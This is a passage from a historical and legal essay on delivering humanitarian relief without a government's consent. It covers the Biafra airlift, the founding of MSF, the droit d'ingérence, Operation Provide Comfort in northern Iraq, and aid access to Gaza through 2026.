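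An agency that was alone in refusing to share names or accept a partner could lose its visas. Human Rights Watch therefore proposed that donors fund only organisations that insisted on independent assessments, confidential lists and regular access. The government would then have found it harder to replace an agency that refused its demands with one that accepted them. Human Rights Watch also wanted agencies to end operations where they could not avoid serious risks and the likely harm to people's rights outweighed the benefits. By that standard, an agency might keep running a warehouse that soldiers occasionally rob, but it would probably have to close a legal aid office that must report its clients to the intelligence services.

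## Private relief without permission: Biafra, MSF and the right to intervene

In 1968, church relief groups flew food into rebel-held Biafra at night without the Nigerian government's permission. As private organisations, they were not bound by the rules on sovereignty. The agencies that stayed in Damascus under Assad, by contrast, thought he would expel them if they refused his terms.

On 30 May 1967, Odumegwu Ojukwu, the military governor of Nigeria's south-eastern region, declared it independent as Biafra. The year before, thousands of Igbos, the region's largest ethnic group, had died in massacres elsewhere in Nigeria. General Yakubu Gowon's federal government went to war to end the secession and blockaded the region. In May 1968 federal troops took Port Harcourt, leaving several million people in an enclave without a seaport, and by the summer there was famine.

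### The night airlift

Irish missionaries first put food on planes that carried weapons from Lisbon. Rony Brauman writes in *Dangerous liaisons* that the Catholic relief organisation Caritas had an agreement with the rebels' main arms supplier. Catholic and Protestant groups later flew their own planes from São Tomé, a Portuguese island off the coast, under the name Joint Church Aid. The Red Cross, which had promised Gowon not to mix relief with arms, flew separately from the island of Fernando Pó and later from Dahomey, now Benin.

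Most flights landed at Uli, a road the Biafrans had widened into a runway. Pilots crossed federal territory in the dark and landed with few lights, because lights would have helped the Nigerian air force aim. From November 1968, a Nigerian plane known as the "intruder" circled Uli almost every night and dropped bombs as relief planes came in, according to the historian Omaka. Few bombs hit the runway. The churches installed beacons and radio equipment and laid aluminium planking from Canada for planes to park on. This raised the strip's capacity to about 35 landings a night.

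Church planes made 5,205 deliveries between September 1968 and January 1970, by Omaka's count. Deliveries averaged seven a night at the start and 17 a night in December 1969, the busiest month. The historian Marie-Luce Desgrandchamps writes in *Biafra* that the churches flew in about 61,000 tons in all and the Red Cross 20,000.

The airlift delivered far too little food. A February 1969 study by the US National Security Council's Interdepartmental Group on Africa estimated that 9,000 tons a month would keep a million people alive on 1,500 calories a day. At that rate, the whole airlift could have fed a million people for about nine months, but relief groups said they were feeding 1.8 million. Feeding centres served meals only twice a week on average. But the tonnage probably understates what the airlift achieved, because many children in the sick bays recovered quickly on its high-protein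 food. Relief workers also vaccinated more than 800,000 young children against measles in the first eight months of 1969.

Counts of deaths among airlift personnel differ. Omaka's figures add up to 16 deaths in Joint Church Aid, none from Nigerian attacks, while George Washington University's *Joint Church Aid (JCA) Forms* puts the number of pilots killed at 25. Omaka's count is probably more reliable because it draws on the Nordic churches' report on the operation and separates crashes from attacks. The churches lost five aircraft to bombing and gunfire.

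On 5 June 1969 a Nigerian fighter shot down a Swedish Red Cross plane bringing relief to Uli. The plane carried Red Cross markings, and its crew were civilians. Nigeria expressed regret but said unauthorised flights were always at risk. It had tolerated the Red Cross's night flights until then, and at the end of June it repeated that it would permit no more. The Red Cross, which had been flying in about half the relief, suspended its airlift. The churches continued whenever crews were willing, but their deliveries fell from 347 in May to 120 in June.

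### What each side refused

Nigeria's government offered to let food in by road, or on daylight flights that stopped for inspection in federal territory, but Biafra's leaders turned these offers down. The American study estimated how much each route could carry.

| Route | Most it could carry in a month | Nigeria's government | Biafra's leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night airlift, as it stood | 8,000–10,000 tons | Tolerated the Red Cross until June 1969, never approved the churches | Accepted |
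| Daylight flights | 18,000 tons | Agreed, with inspection | Refused without outside guarantees |
| Land corridor | 30,000 tons | Refused at first, then agreed | Agreed at first, then refused |
| River corridor | 30,000 tons, in the months when boats could use it | Refused Biafra's route and offered another | Proposed a route ending near Uli |

A land corridor could have brought in at least three times as much food as the night airlift at about the same cost. However, each side wanted the relief route to support its claim to sovereignty over Biafra. Food arriving through federal territory would imply that Lagos was in charge, while food coming straight from abroad would imply that Biafra was a state.

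Both sides also had military reasons for opposing some relief routes. Nigeria wanted to stop the arms flights, and it rejected the river route to Oguta because protecting that route would have shielded Uli from capture. Ojukwu thought the federal army would use a relief road to attack him. Many Biafrans believed that food from Nigeria would be poisoned. In *Next Steps in Nigeria-Biafra*, Henry Kissinger (1969) told Nixon that the Biafrans' more important fear was that federal jets would use daylight relief flights as cover for a surprise raid.

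The best chance of an agreement came in September 1969, when the Red Cross and Nigeria signed a plan for inspected daylight flights over a trial period. *Statement by Secretary of State Rogers* reports that the United States had obtained Nigeria's solemn assurance that it would not attack the planes, and that other governments had offered observers to travel on them. Biafra still refused. In its reply, recorded in the US State Department's *Telegram 3001 From the Embassy in Ivory Coast*, it demanded a guarantee from a third party that could punish Nigeria for breaking its word, and complained that nobody asked Nigeria to separate its own relief supplies from its arms imports.

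Ojukwu's distrust was reasonable. Uli was Biafra's only link with the outside world, and federal troops had already captured one airfield set aside for relief. But he was also protecting his arms supply, and Omaka thinks this was probably one reason he rejected both the land corridor and the daylight flights. A week after rejecting the daylight flights, Biafra accepted an American plan to use the Cross River, though the river would be too low to carry much for several months.

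Nigeria was sometimes unreasonable too. In August 1968 Gowon refused a relief airstrip that Ojukwu had offered, because it was likely to fall to federal troops soon and he thought the Red Cross was presenting him with a fait accompli. In mid-1969 two American-funded relief boats waited in Lagos harbour because neither side would promise them safe passage.

The tests for arbitrary refusal postdate this war and mostly concern a single government that withholds consent. By those tests, Nigeria's demand to inspect cargo was legitimate. But its offer of daylight flights could not feed anyone once Biafra had rejected it, and the people in the enclave had no say in Ojukwu's decisions. Nigeria could still choose between tolerating the night flights and letting more people starve. Gowon complained to foreign envoys that his objection to night flights had drawn fierce protest while Ojukwu's rejection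 of daylight flights had not. His complaint had some merit, though his own government had imposed the blockade.

### Whether the airlift prolonged the war

Ian Smillie, a Canadian writer on aid, later argued that the airlift had prolonged the war by 18 months. Many Nigerian officers had said something similar at the time. They thought the relief planes protected the arms planes, since both landed at Uli on the same nights and bomber crews could not easily tell them apart. By October 1969 the American relief coordinator, Clyde Ferguson, was telling Biafran officials that Nigeria no longer accused relief planes of carrying weapons, only of providing cover.

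Biafra's refusal to separate the two kinds of flight suggests that it valued this cover. It is unclear how much the cover helped, though, because the Nigerian air force bombed Uli anyway, and its radar could not plot the height and speed of planes well enough to intercept them at night. Relief planes might also have taken landing slots from arms planes, since the strip could handle only 25 to 30 landings a night in early 1969.

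The evidence about money is stronger. The agencies hired more than 300 trucks and paid other local costs, which brought foreign currency to a government whose own banknotes were worthless abroad. Desgrandchamps considers it undeniable that relief supported Biafra's war economy and helped pay for weapons, though she does not estimate how much. The Red Cross saw the danger and tried to limit what its staff spent in Biafra.

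Foreign sympathy also encouraged Biafra's leaders to hold out. But France was secretly arming them, and those weapons might have kept Biafra fighting even without relief flights. Biafra fought on for seven months after the Red Cross airlift stopped in June 1969, but this is weak evidence against Smillie because the churches' flights had recovered by July.

The airlift's organisers replied that they had no other way to reach starving people. They also insisted on distributing the food themselves instead of leaving it to Biafran officials. But they did not all agree that the flights should continue. In the last months of the war, the World Council of Churches, which represented the Protestant side of the airlift, doubted whether it was right to continue the flights without questioning the conditions that Biafra's leaders imposed.

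Estimates of the war's death toll range from about 500,000 to 2 million or more, with most deaths caused by hunger and disease. In the summer of 1968, relief agencies reported 5,000 to 10,000 deaths a day. Those figures were guesses, made while Markpress, a Geneva publicity agency that Biafra had hired, was publicizing the famine to journalists. Any estimate of how many lives the airlift saved is just as rough.

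If Smillie is right about the 18 months, the war would have ended in mid-1968 without the airlift, before most of the flights. Whether that would have saved lives depends on how the federal side would have treated the Biafrans. Gowon declared an amnesty when Biafra surrendered in January 1970, and the extermination that Biafrans feared did not follow. The Red Cross had sent about 80,000 tons of relief to areas that federal troops had retaken, so defeat did not have to mean starvation. These facts favour the critics, but the priests who started flying in 1968, two years after the massacres, could not have known how the war would end. The airlift probably lengthened the war, though nobody has shown by how much.

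### How MSF began

According to a popular story, the medical charity MSF began with this war. MSF's *The founding* starts with six people who went to Biafra for the Red Cross in 1968, including the doctors Max Récamier and Bernard Kouchner. As Kouchner and others later told it, they saw a genocide, the Red Cross forbade them to speak about it, and they broke with the organisation to create one that would both treat victims and speak out. They compared the Red Cross's silence over Biafra with its silence about the Nazi death camps.

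Parts of this account are true. Kouchner did go to the press when he came home, although the Red Cross required its staff to keep quiet, and he set up a committee against genocide in Biafra. But French Red Cross teams reached Biafra only in September 1968, after the churches had started the airlift. Desgrandchamps points out that it was Joint Church Aid and the Red Cross itself that forced their way across Nigeria's borders. The Red Cross's sharpest critics in the summer of 1968 were partner organisations, which complained of delays and amateurism. According to Maillard's *1968-2008 : le Biafra ou le sens de l’humanitaire* (2008), Kouchner largely avoided criticising the Red Cross in what he wrote on his return.

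The doctors' public testimony was also less independent than it looked. France supported Biafra, and the testimony suited its policy. Brauman says that French intelligence paid Markpress, which spread the charge of genocide. In February 1969 some 30 doctors, pilots and journalists, including several future founders of MSF, repeated the charge in an open letter and wrote of "death camps". The doctors may well have believed this, since they were treating starving children every day. However, Igbos under federal rule were treated much like other Nigerians, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to exterminate them.

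MSF was founded in December 1971, almost two years after Biafra's surrender. The Biafra veterans merged with another group of doctors, whom the medical journal *Tonus* had recruited after a cyclone in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. Under MSF's first charter, members were not to comment publicly on what they saw. Brauman, who joined later and became its president, says that the public witnessing MSF is known for began only after the founders had left.

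Brauman has a stake in the dispute, since his side kept MSF after the 1979 split with Kouchner's group, and Kouchner went on to found Médecins du Monde. Kouchner calls the new version "revisionism". Maillard, whose article appeared in Médecins du Monde's journal, accepts that critics have exposed a myth. But Brauman attributes MSF's rise to emergency ambulances, cheap long-haul travel and television, and Maillard objects that this does not explain why so many doctors and donors found the founders' story convincing.

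Desgrandchamps (2012) argues in *'Organising the unpredictable'* that the attention to speaking out has hidden a larger change. Private organisations that had mainly raised money were now running operations abroad, and the Red Cross had to reform its management and recruit more professionally to keep up.

### Afghanistan, Eritrea and Tigray

MSF's founders had worked in Biafra for another organization. MSF began sending its own doctors across borders without permission on a large scale after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Teams from MSF and other French medical groups walked in from Pakistan, often for days over mountain passes, with medicines on pack animals. They ran small clinics in valleys held by the mujahideen, the rebels fighting Soviet troops and the government in Kabul.

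Soviet aircraft bombed several of the clinics. In 1983 government forces captured Philippe Augoyard, a French doctor from another organisation, and a court in Kabul sentenced him to eight years in prison, though the government released him within months. The doctors also depended on rebel commanders, who guarded them and decided where they could work. They reached only a small share of the people who needed care, but in many valleys they were the only doctors.

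Trucks from Sudan carried roughly 750,000 tons of relief into Eritrea and Tigray over ten years, about nine times as much as the planes took to Biafra. Rebel movements held most of the countryside in these two northern regions of what was then Ethiopia, and Ethiopia's military government would not let food cross the front lines to them. From 1981 a group of mainly Protestant agencies in Khartoum, the Emergency Relief Desk, supplied food to the rebels' relief organisations. The trucks drove at night and hid from Ethiopian jets by day. Western governments quietly paid for much of the operation while keeping up relations with Ethiopia.

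Unlike the churches in Biafra, these agencies let organisations tied to the rebels distribute the food. Those organisations knew the villages and had the people's trust, but donors had to rely heavily on the organisations' own reports. In 2010 former members of the Tigrayan rebel movement told the BBC that the movement had spent millions of dollars of relief money on weapons. Aid agencies and other veterans disputed this, and the BBC apologised for implying that the money had come from the Band Aid charity.

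Agencies that worked in Ethiopia with the government's consent also faced problems. In 1985 the government expelled MSF's French section, which had accused it of using aid to move people by force from the north to the south.

### *Droit d'ingérence*

By the late 1980s private groups had shown that they could cross borders without permission, but at some risk and on a limited scale. Kouchner wanted states to make such relief legal. In 1987 he and Mario Bettati, a law professor in Paris, organised a conference on the subject and published a book, *Le devoir d'ingérence* ("the duty to intervene"). The doctrine became known as the *droit d'ingérence*, or right to intervene.

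They argued that victims in mortal danger have a right to life and therefore a right to be helped. That right would mean little if a government could keep helpers out, so they thought sovereignty must give way far enough to let helpers in. Volunteers had already acted on a moral duty to help, and Kouchner thought states should now turn that duty into law.

The argument is appealing, but its last step has the same gap as the claim that an arbitrary refusal permits outsiders to enter. A starving person's right to food puts a duty on the government, but proponents still have to show why that duty gives outsiders a right of entry.

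France took the idea to the UN General Assembly, which adopted resolution 43/131 without a vote on 8 December 1988. The resolution calls leaving victims without help "a threat to human life and an offence to human dignity". It recognises the contribution of private organisations, describes access to victims as essential, and invites states that need help to make relief work easier. But it reaffirms those states' sovereignty and gives them the main role in starting, organising and carrying out relief. It refers to natural disasters and "similar emergency situations" but does not mention war.

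Resolution 45/100, adopted on 14 December 1990, added the idea of relief corridors, temporary routes for emergency food and medicine. The affected government was to help set them up, so it could still refuse. Neither resolution was binding or gave anyone a right to enter without consent. A year later the Assembly stated in resolution 46/182 that relief should have the affected country's consent.

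Bettati compared the corridors to innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to sail through a country's coastal waters without permission. The comparison is weak because states accepted innocent passage as law, and because a ship keeps moving while a convoy stops to hand out supplies in a war zone.

Many former colonies thought the French doctrine of *ingérence* (intervention) resembled colonial justifications for entering weaker countries for their own good. In 2000 the Group of 77, which by then had more than 130 developing countries as members, rejected "the so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention" as having no basis in the UN Charter. The statement came a year after NATO bombed Yugoslavia and was aimed mainly at military action. The doctrine's supporters could fairly answer that delivering medicine is different from bombing. But *ingérence* covered both, and Kouchner never drew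 a firm line between them. In 2008 he was still pressing for relief to be imposed on a government, this time in Myanmar.

Lawyers at the Red Cross objected for a different reason, which was that impartial organisations could already offer relief under the law of war, and calling it "intervention" would give governments a new reason to refuse it.

MSF came to reject the doctrine too. Its doctors had crossed into Afghanistan without states having a right to intervene, so they had no use for one, and such a right could make any clinic look like preparation for a military intervention. Maillard describes MSF's later narrowing of its work to emergency care as partly a response to the military-humanitarian operations that Kouchner seemed to favour. MSF still crossed borders. In 2012, when the Syrian government would not admit it, MSF opened a hospital in northern Syria without permission, but with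 the agreement of the people who controlled the area.

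## Relief under military protection: northern Iraq in 1991

Private agencies that entered a country without permission mostly relied on local fighters for protection. In northern Iraq in April 1991, foreign armies provided that protection. They brought supplies to Kurds stranded on the Turkish border, then occupied a strip of Iraqi territory so that the Kurds could go home. The United States led the effort and called it Operation Provide Comfort.

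An American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in February 1991. During the war President George H. W. Bush had urged Iraqis to force Saddam Hussein from power, and in March Shia Muslims in the south and Kurds in the north rebelled. Saddam still had tanks and armed helicopters, and he crushed both revolts within weeks. His forces had killed thousands of Kurds with chemical weapons in 1988, so whole towns fled as his army approached.

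About 400,000 people, most of them Kurds, reached the mountains on the Turkish border, and another 1.3 million fled to Iran, according to the US Centers for Disease Control's *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* (1991). Iran let the refugees in, but Turkey closed its border, so people camped on snowy slopes. Turkey was fighting Kurdish rebels of its own and still housed Iraqi Kurds who had fled in 1988.

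### From airdrops to a protected zone

American cargo planes based at Incirlik in Turkey began dropping supplies on 7 April, according to the U.S. Air Force's *1991*. They delivered up to 600 pallets a day, but the Air Force acknowledges that the drops were less effective than it had hoped. It later concluded that it needed more accurate drops and goods better suited to the refugees. By mid-July its planes had carried more than 7,000 tons of relief. If all of it had been food, it would have fed 400,000 people for about two months by the standard American officials had used for Biafra.

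On 8 April the British prime minister, John Major, proposed "safe havens" inside Iraq. Bush was wary of sending troops into an Iraqi civil war, but he agreed on 16 April. US marines entered Zakho, an Iraqi town near the border, four days later. The American commander, Lieutenant General John Shalikashvili, told Iraqi officers to pull their forces back, and they withdrew with almost no fighting. The operation grew to more than 20,000 troops from 13 countries. The United States also barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel.

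The operation in northern Iraq had an easy start because Iraq's army had just lost a war and the coalition already had planes, ships and soldiers nearby. Few governments planning a similar operation could count on these conditions.

### What resolution 688 allowed

On 5 April, two days before the first airdrops, the Security Council adopted resolution 688 by ten votes to three. Cuba, Yemen and Zimbabwe voted against it, and China and India abstained. The Council condemned the repression of Iraqi civilians and found that its consequences threatened peace and security in the region. It demanded an end to the repression and insisted that Iraq give humanitarian organisations immediate access to everyone in need in all parts of the country.

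The resolution did not authorise anyone to enter Iraq if the government refused. It does not mention Chapter VII of the UN Charter, under which the Council can authorise force, or contain the phrase "all necessary means", which the Council had used to authorise the war over Kuwait. It reaffirms Iraq's sovereignty and recalls Article 2(7) of the Charter, which generally keeps the UN out of a state's domestic affairs. The Council appealed to all member states to contribute to the relief effort, but this appeal did not authorise them to send troops.

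It is debatable whether resolution 688 was binding on Iraq, and the ICRC puts the question to students in its casebook. Even a binding duty to admit relief would not have given other states the right to enter Iraq by force. In this respect, the resolution is closer to the Security Council's February 2014 demand for access to Syria than to its July 2014 resolution, which allowed aid to enter without Syria's consent.

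The United States said its operation was consistent with resolution 688. Bush conceded that some people might call it interference in Iraq's internal affairs, but he thought the refugees' plight was overwhelming. France also relied on the resolution, and its ambassador told the Council that human rights abuses on this scale concerned all states. Bernard Kouchner, by then a junior minister in Paris, saw the operation as an example of the *droit d'ingérence*.

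Britain at first cited the resolution too. But in 1992 Anthony Aust, a Foreign Office lawyer, told a parliamentary committee that the UN had not specifically mandated the operation, and that the states involved had acted under a customary right of humanitarian intervention. Aust read the resolution more accurately than the American and French governments did, but his argument relied on a right that few other states accepted.

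Iraq protested that the troops violated its sovereignty and territorial integrity. Iraq had the better legal case on the troops' entry, even though its treatment of the Kurds was indefensible. The early airdrops resemble the single emergency delivery that Gillard thinks a plea of necessity might excuse. Keeping a government's army out of part of its own country for months is much harder to excuse on that ground.

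UN agencies worked under a separate agreement, which Iraq signed on 18 April, two days before the marines entered Zakho. It let the UN bring in relief and open humanitarian centres around the country. In May Iraq also accepted up to 500 lightly armed UN guards. Iraq argued that the agreement made foreign troops unnecessary. Although Iraq had signed under heavy pressure, its consent gave the UN a legal basis to take over relief in the zone without relying on the coalition's disputed authority.

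### Deaths in the mountain camps

*Operation Provide Comfort*, a study in the US Defense Department's technical archive, repeats press reports that nearly 2,000 Kurds were dying each day in the mountains. The health surveys suggest a much lower figure.

MSF teams and American special forces counted deaths in the main border camps, though this was harder in camps without fixed burial sites. In May, as families passed through a transit camp at Zakho on their way home, health workers took a census of its 17,863 residents to estimate how many people had died since 29 March. They also weighed and measured a sample of 816 children under five.

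| Dates in 1991 | Deaths per 10,000 people per day | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 4–18 April | 4.0 to 10.4 | Counts in three border camps |
| 13–26 April | 5.7 | Zakho census |
| 27 April–10 May | 2.2 | Zakho census |
| 3–9 May | Less than 2 | Counts in four border camps |

According to the census, about 1.7% of the refugees died in eight weeks. CDC applied that rate to all 400,000 and estimated that at least 6,700 people had died on the Turkish border, about 500 of whom would have died at home in normal times. At the census's peak death rate, about 230 people would have died each day across the camps. The true total was probably higher, because a census of survivors misses families in which everyone died. The census also covered only one transit camp, which may not represent the rest. But no plausible correction would bring the daily figure close to 2,000.

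Children under five made up about 18% of the people in the border camps and 63% of the deaths in the census. Yip and Sharp (1993), in *Acute malnutrition and high childhood mortality related to diarrhea*, estimated that 12% of all infants died in the first two months. The main cause was diarrhoea. In early April, surveys found that up to 70% of the refugees had diarrhoea on the day they were asked, and laboratories confirmed cholera in two camps.

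Food alone could not have prevented most of these deaths. Only 4.1% of the children measured at Zakho were acutely malnourished. The rate was higher among one-year-olds, at 13.5%, probably because repeated diarrhoea had kept them from absorbing food. The babies mainly needed clean water, latrines and oral rehydration salts, a cheap mixture that replaces the fluid lost through diarrhoea. Yip and Sharp stress that the deaths came quickly even though the population had been healthy and relief came promptly. They wanted relief agencies to work on water and sanitation from the start, alongside the usual food and medicine.

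The timing of aid mattered as much as its type. Death rates peaked within the first month. *Famine-affected, refugee, and displaced populations* (1992), a set of CDC recommendations, describes the same pattern in other crises, with the most severe losses occurring when relief was just starting. In camps like these, three weeks of negotiating over access, as in Myanmar, would have lasted through most of the deadliest period.

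Deaths fell sharply before most people had left the mountains, so relief in the camps is a better explanation for most of the improvement than the protected zone in Iraq. Special forces arrived in the second week of April, organised the distribution of food and tents, and worked with private agencies on water and latrines. Warmer weather may have helped too, and some of the weakest children had already died. CDC called the military's contribution unique, mainly because its helicopters and supply system could reach remote places, but said poor coordination had caused delays at first.

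Much of this work required soldiers' equipment and organisation rather than their weapons. It also depended on Turkey allowing the coalition to use its bases and roads. The troops' ability to fight mattered more when the refugees then had to decide whether it was safe to go home.

### Why the return was quick

The coalition could have built large camps and supplied them for years, but Turkey did not want them and the mountains were a poor site. The Marine Corps Association's *Operation PROVIDE COMFORT* explains that the streams that supplied many refugees would soon dry up in the summer heat. The planners therefore had only weeks to persuade about half a million people to come down voluntarily.

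Fred Cuny, an American engineer who had worked in disaster relief for about twenty years, proposed taking the refugees home instead of maintaining camps for them. Turkey's president had also suggested a haven inside Iraq, but Cuny helped turn the general idea into a practical plan in which troops would secure Zakho, families would stop briefly in tents on the plain, and supplies would reach them there by road. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Есть ли у вас право на защиту* overstates his formal role by crediting him with coordinating the refugee work, since generals commanded the operation.

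British medical teams ran stations along the route, while Canadian, French and Dutch teams helped reopen clinics in the towns. Many refugees came from Dohuk, a city just outside the original zone, and would not return while Saddam's soldiers and secret police were there. In late May Iraq agreed to withdraw them, and a small group of coalition soldiers and UN staff moved in. By 6 June only about 10,000 people remained in the border camps.

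The plan worked quickly because many of the refugees were city people whose homes were a day or two's journey away. They had fled an army rather than drought or the loss of their land, so removing that army dealt with their main reason for staying in the mountains. The plan would have done little for people whose houses and fields were gone.

### The larger flight to Iran

Iran received more than three times as many refugees as reached the Turkish border, but much less foreign help per refugee. The UN led the relief effort there, and the Iranian government carried much of the burden. Aid to refugees in Iran did not require Iraq's consent, so international law cannot explain the difference. Politics explains it better, because Turkey was a NATO ally with an American air base, and foreign television crews were at the camps. Iran had had no diplomatic relations with the United States since 1980.

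CDC gave no death rates for the refugees in Iran, so its report cannot show which relief effort achieved more. Most of the refugees in Iran also went home during 1991, many to areas that coalition troops never entered. Kurdish leaders had begun negotiating with Saddam in April, which may have reassured some refugees. The troops probably made the return from the Turkish border faster and safer, but they were not the only reason Kurds went home.

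### Twelve years of protection

Coalition ground troops had left northern Iraq by mid-July. Aircraft continued to patrol the no-fly zone from Incirlik, and Turkey's parliament had to renew permission for the flights every six months. This requirement gave Turkey some of the leverage over the Kurds' protection that Russia later had over aid to north-west Syria.

In October 1991 Saddam withdrew his troops and officials from most of the Kurdish region and blockaded it. The Kurds elected a parliament in May 1992 and began to govern themselves, but they were under both Saddam's blockade and the UN's sanctions on Iraq, and relied heavily on foreign aid. The two main Kurdish parties then fought each other, and in August 1996 one of them invited Saddam's army to help it capture Erbil, the regional capital. The ban on flights did not stop his tanks, and the United States evacuated nearly 7,000 Kurds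 to Guam, according to the U.S. Air Force.

In April 1994 two American fighter jets patrolling the no-fly zone mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. On 1 January 1997 the United States renamed the mission Operation Northern Watch because enforcing the no-fly zone had long replaced relief as its main purpose. France withdrew from the northern patrols then. The mission ended on 1 May 2003, after the American-led invasion had overthrown Saddam. Iraq's 2005 constitution recognised the Kurdistan Region.

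Many Kurds would call those years a success, because they gained a government of their own after Saddam had gassed them. Those years are also a warning to other states deciding whether to admit protected relief, because an operation that began with food and tents ended with Baghdad losing control of much of the north for more than a decade. The US Air Force itself concluded that planners needed a clear exit strategy.

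### The case for a precedent

Supporters can point to the Council's finding that the consequences of repression inside a country threatened international peace. That finding made it easier for the Council to act in later crises, including Somalia in 1992. Supporters can also point out that several governments sent troops without Iraq's consent, that few others seriously tried to stop them, and that hundreds of thousands of people went home. Britain relied on the same right of humanitarian intervention over Kosovo in 1999, before governments agreed on the responsibility to protect.

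The legal case for this kind of intervention is weaker than the political case. In 1991 the coalition's governments mostly cited a Security Council resolution that did not authorise troops, so their actions are poor evidence of a new customary rule. Only Britain clearly claimed a general right, and it did so a year later. The no-fly zones over Bosnia in 1992 and Libya in 2011 followed the Iraqi model, but the Council had approved both.

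Governments also used the model selectively. The Council reduced the UN force in Rwanda during the genocide of 1994, and a year later Dutch peacekeepers failed to protect Srebrenica, a Bosnian town that the UN had declared a safe area. According to Kommersant, Cuny believed that humanitarian operations become possible only when moral need coincides with political interests. The response in Iraq in 1991 is consistent with his view, since the Shia rebels in the south received no protected zone even though resolution 688 applied to the whole country.

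The operation has remained more useful as a model for planning relief. In August 2014, Islamic State fighters trapped about 40,000 members of the Yazidi minority on a mountain in northern Iraq. Jefferson Public Radio (2014) described Provide Comfort as experience the US military could draw on. American planes again dropped food and water, but this time Iraq's government had asked for help.

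## Choosing a route when land crossings are shut: Gaza

Relief for Gaza needs the permission of Israel, which is not the local government, whereas in northern Iraq it was the country's own government whose consent was in question. Hamas, an Islamist group, took power in Gaza in 2007, and the Palestinian Authority represents Palestinians internationally, but Israel controls the coast, the airspace and the crossings from Israel into Gaza. In May 2024 the Israeli army also captured the Gaza side of Rafah, the crossing from Egypt.

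On 7 October 2023 Hamas and other armed groups killed more than 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. Israel declared war and cut off food, medicine and fuel to more than 2 million people in Gaza. It has opened, restricted and closed the crossings several times since, and outsiders have tried to send food by parachute, over a floating pier and in small boats.

### What an occupier owes

A government can refuse relief for its own territory if it has a valid reason, but an occupying power cannot. Under Article 59 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, if people in occupied territory lack adequate supplies, the occupier "shall agree to relief schemes" and facilitate them. The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025), an advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly, describes this duty as unconditional. The occupier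 may search the goods and, in principle, choose which impartial organisations bring them, but it must let in enough relief and may never cite security to suspend all of it.

The judges found unanimously that Israel must make sure Gaza's people have the essentials of life, and voted ten to one that it must facilitate UN relief. They did not rule on whether Israel had broken the law, because the Assembly had not asked them to. The opinion is not binding, and Israel quickly rejected it, according to JusticeInfo's *ICJ orders Israel to allow aid into Gaza*.

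Israel has long said that its occupation of Gaza ended when it withdrew in 2005. The Court replied that an occupier's duties grow with its control, and that Israel's control had grown since October 2023. As evidence, it cited the territory Israeli troops held and the fact that Israel had blocked all aid in the spring of 2025. The blocked aid is weak evidence of occupation, since a besieging army can also keep food out of a city it has never entered. The presence of troops is better evidence, though less so for the areas that Hamas still ran.

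The dispute over whether Israel occupies Gaza matters less than it seems. Even a warring party that occupies no territory must let impartial relief through to civilians in need, and a ban on all food for 11 weeks would fail the ordinary tests for a lawful refusal. If Israel is an occupying power, the main difference is that its reasons for refusing are irrelevant.

Israel also argued that it need not admit UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, because UNRWA was not impartial. UN investigators examined 19 UNRWA employees, and the agency dismissed nine who might have taken part in the October attack. Israel claimed that at least 1,462 of UNRWA's employees in Gaza, nearly 12%, belonged to Hamas or other armed groups. The Court found that Israel had not substantiated this claim, and saw no evidence that UNRWA discriminated among the people it helped. Israel could have replaced UNRWA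 with another impartial body able to feed the population, but it had no replacement ready when it closed the crossings.

### Whether Hamas was taking the aid

Israel justified the closure of March 2025 partly by saying that Hamas was stealing supplies and using them to finance its operations. The best evidence on this is an internal analysis by USAID, then the US government's aid agency, which Reuters reported in July 2025. Officials reviewed 156 cases in which partner organisations had lost American-funded supplies, and found no report that Hamas had benefited. The analysis could have missed such cases, because partners may hesitate to accuse the group that governs where they work, many of the thieves were unidentified, and nobody can check whether a family receiving aid has a member in Hamas.

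In September 2025 the UN's tracking system recorded 29,200 tonnes of aid delivered to Gaza's crossings, but only about 8,200 tonnes reached the intended civilian destination (UN, 2025). The UN reports that hungry crowds emptied many of the trucks and armed men seized others. This shows that order had broken down, not that Hamas was systematically stealing aid.

Looting is also more profitable when food is scarce. Switch TV reported that UNRWA's head, Philippe Lazzarini, said agencies had delivered aid without diversion during the early 2025 ceasefire, when hundreds of trucks entered every day. He had an interest in saying so, but it makes sense that fewer people would rob a truck for flour they could buy cheaply in the market. Closing the crossings was therefore a poor way to prevent theft, even if Israel was right about Hamas.

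### Access from 2023 to late 2026

The truck average for October 2024 comes from UNRWA, as reported in TRT World's *'Endlessly horrific': UN warns aid to Gaza dwindling further*. DW quoted the pre-war level from Riad Othman of Medico International, a German human rights organisation. The UN's tonnages cover only aid registered with its tracking system, so they leave out commercial goods and some private relief.

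| Period | What entered Gaza | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2023 | 500–600 trucks a day, including commercial goods | Medico International |
| October 2024 | 37 trucks a day | UNRWA |
| Ceasefire from 19 January 2025 | 500–600 trucks a day | UNRWA |
| 2 March to 18 May 2025 | No aid | UN |
| August 2025 | 30,400 tonnes, or about 980 a day | UN |
| September 2025 | 29,200 tonnes, or about 970 a day | UN |
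| First 11 days of the October 2025 ceasefire | About 89 trucks a day | Gaza's media office |

On 22 August 2025 the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the international system for grading hunger, found famine in Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City. Israel called the finding methodologically flawed and said the aid it had let in far exceeded civilians' immediate needs. But OCHA had recorded that 204 people, including 51 children, had died from malnutrition since 1 July.

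The ceasefire that began on 10 October 2025 provided for 600 trucks a day. Gaza's Hamas-run media office said far fewer came. The World Food Programme also said supplies were well below its target of 2,000 tons a day and that only two crossings were working, according to TRT World's *Aid to Gaza far below target as only two crossings remain open*.

By November 2026 the dispute was mostly about shelter and equipment. COGAT, the Israeli defence ministry body that controls what enters Gaza, said that more than 91,000 tents and 8,200 truckloads of winter supplies had gone in and that enough food was entering (JNS's *Israel says more than 91,000 tents, 8,200 truckloads of winter supplies* (2026)). OCHA counted more than 150,000 tents still waiting outside, most of them in Egypt (Libnanews' *Gaza* (2026)). These figures can both be right, since COGAT counted tents that had entered and OCHA counted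 tents that had not. The EU complained that some essential goods could enter only one day a week because Israel classed them as having possible military uses (Libnanews' *Gaza* (2026)). Deutschlandfunk's *Gazastreifen* (2026) reported that Israel's military said it had to check some goods to keep Hamas from misusing them.

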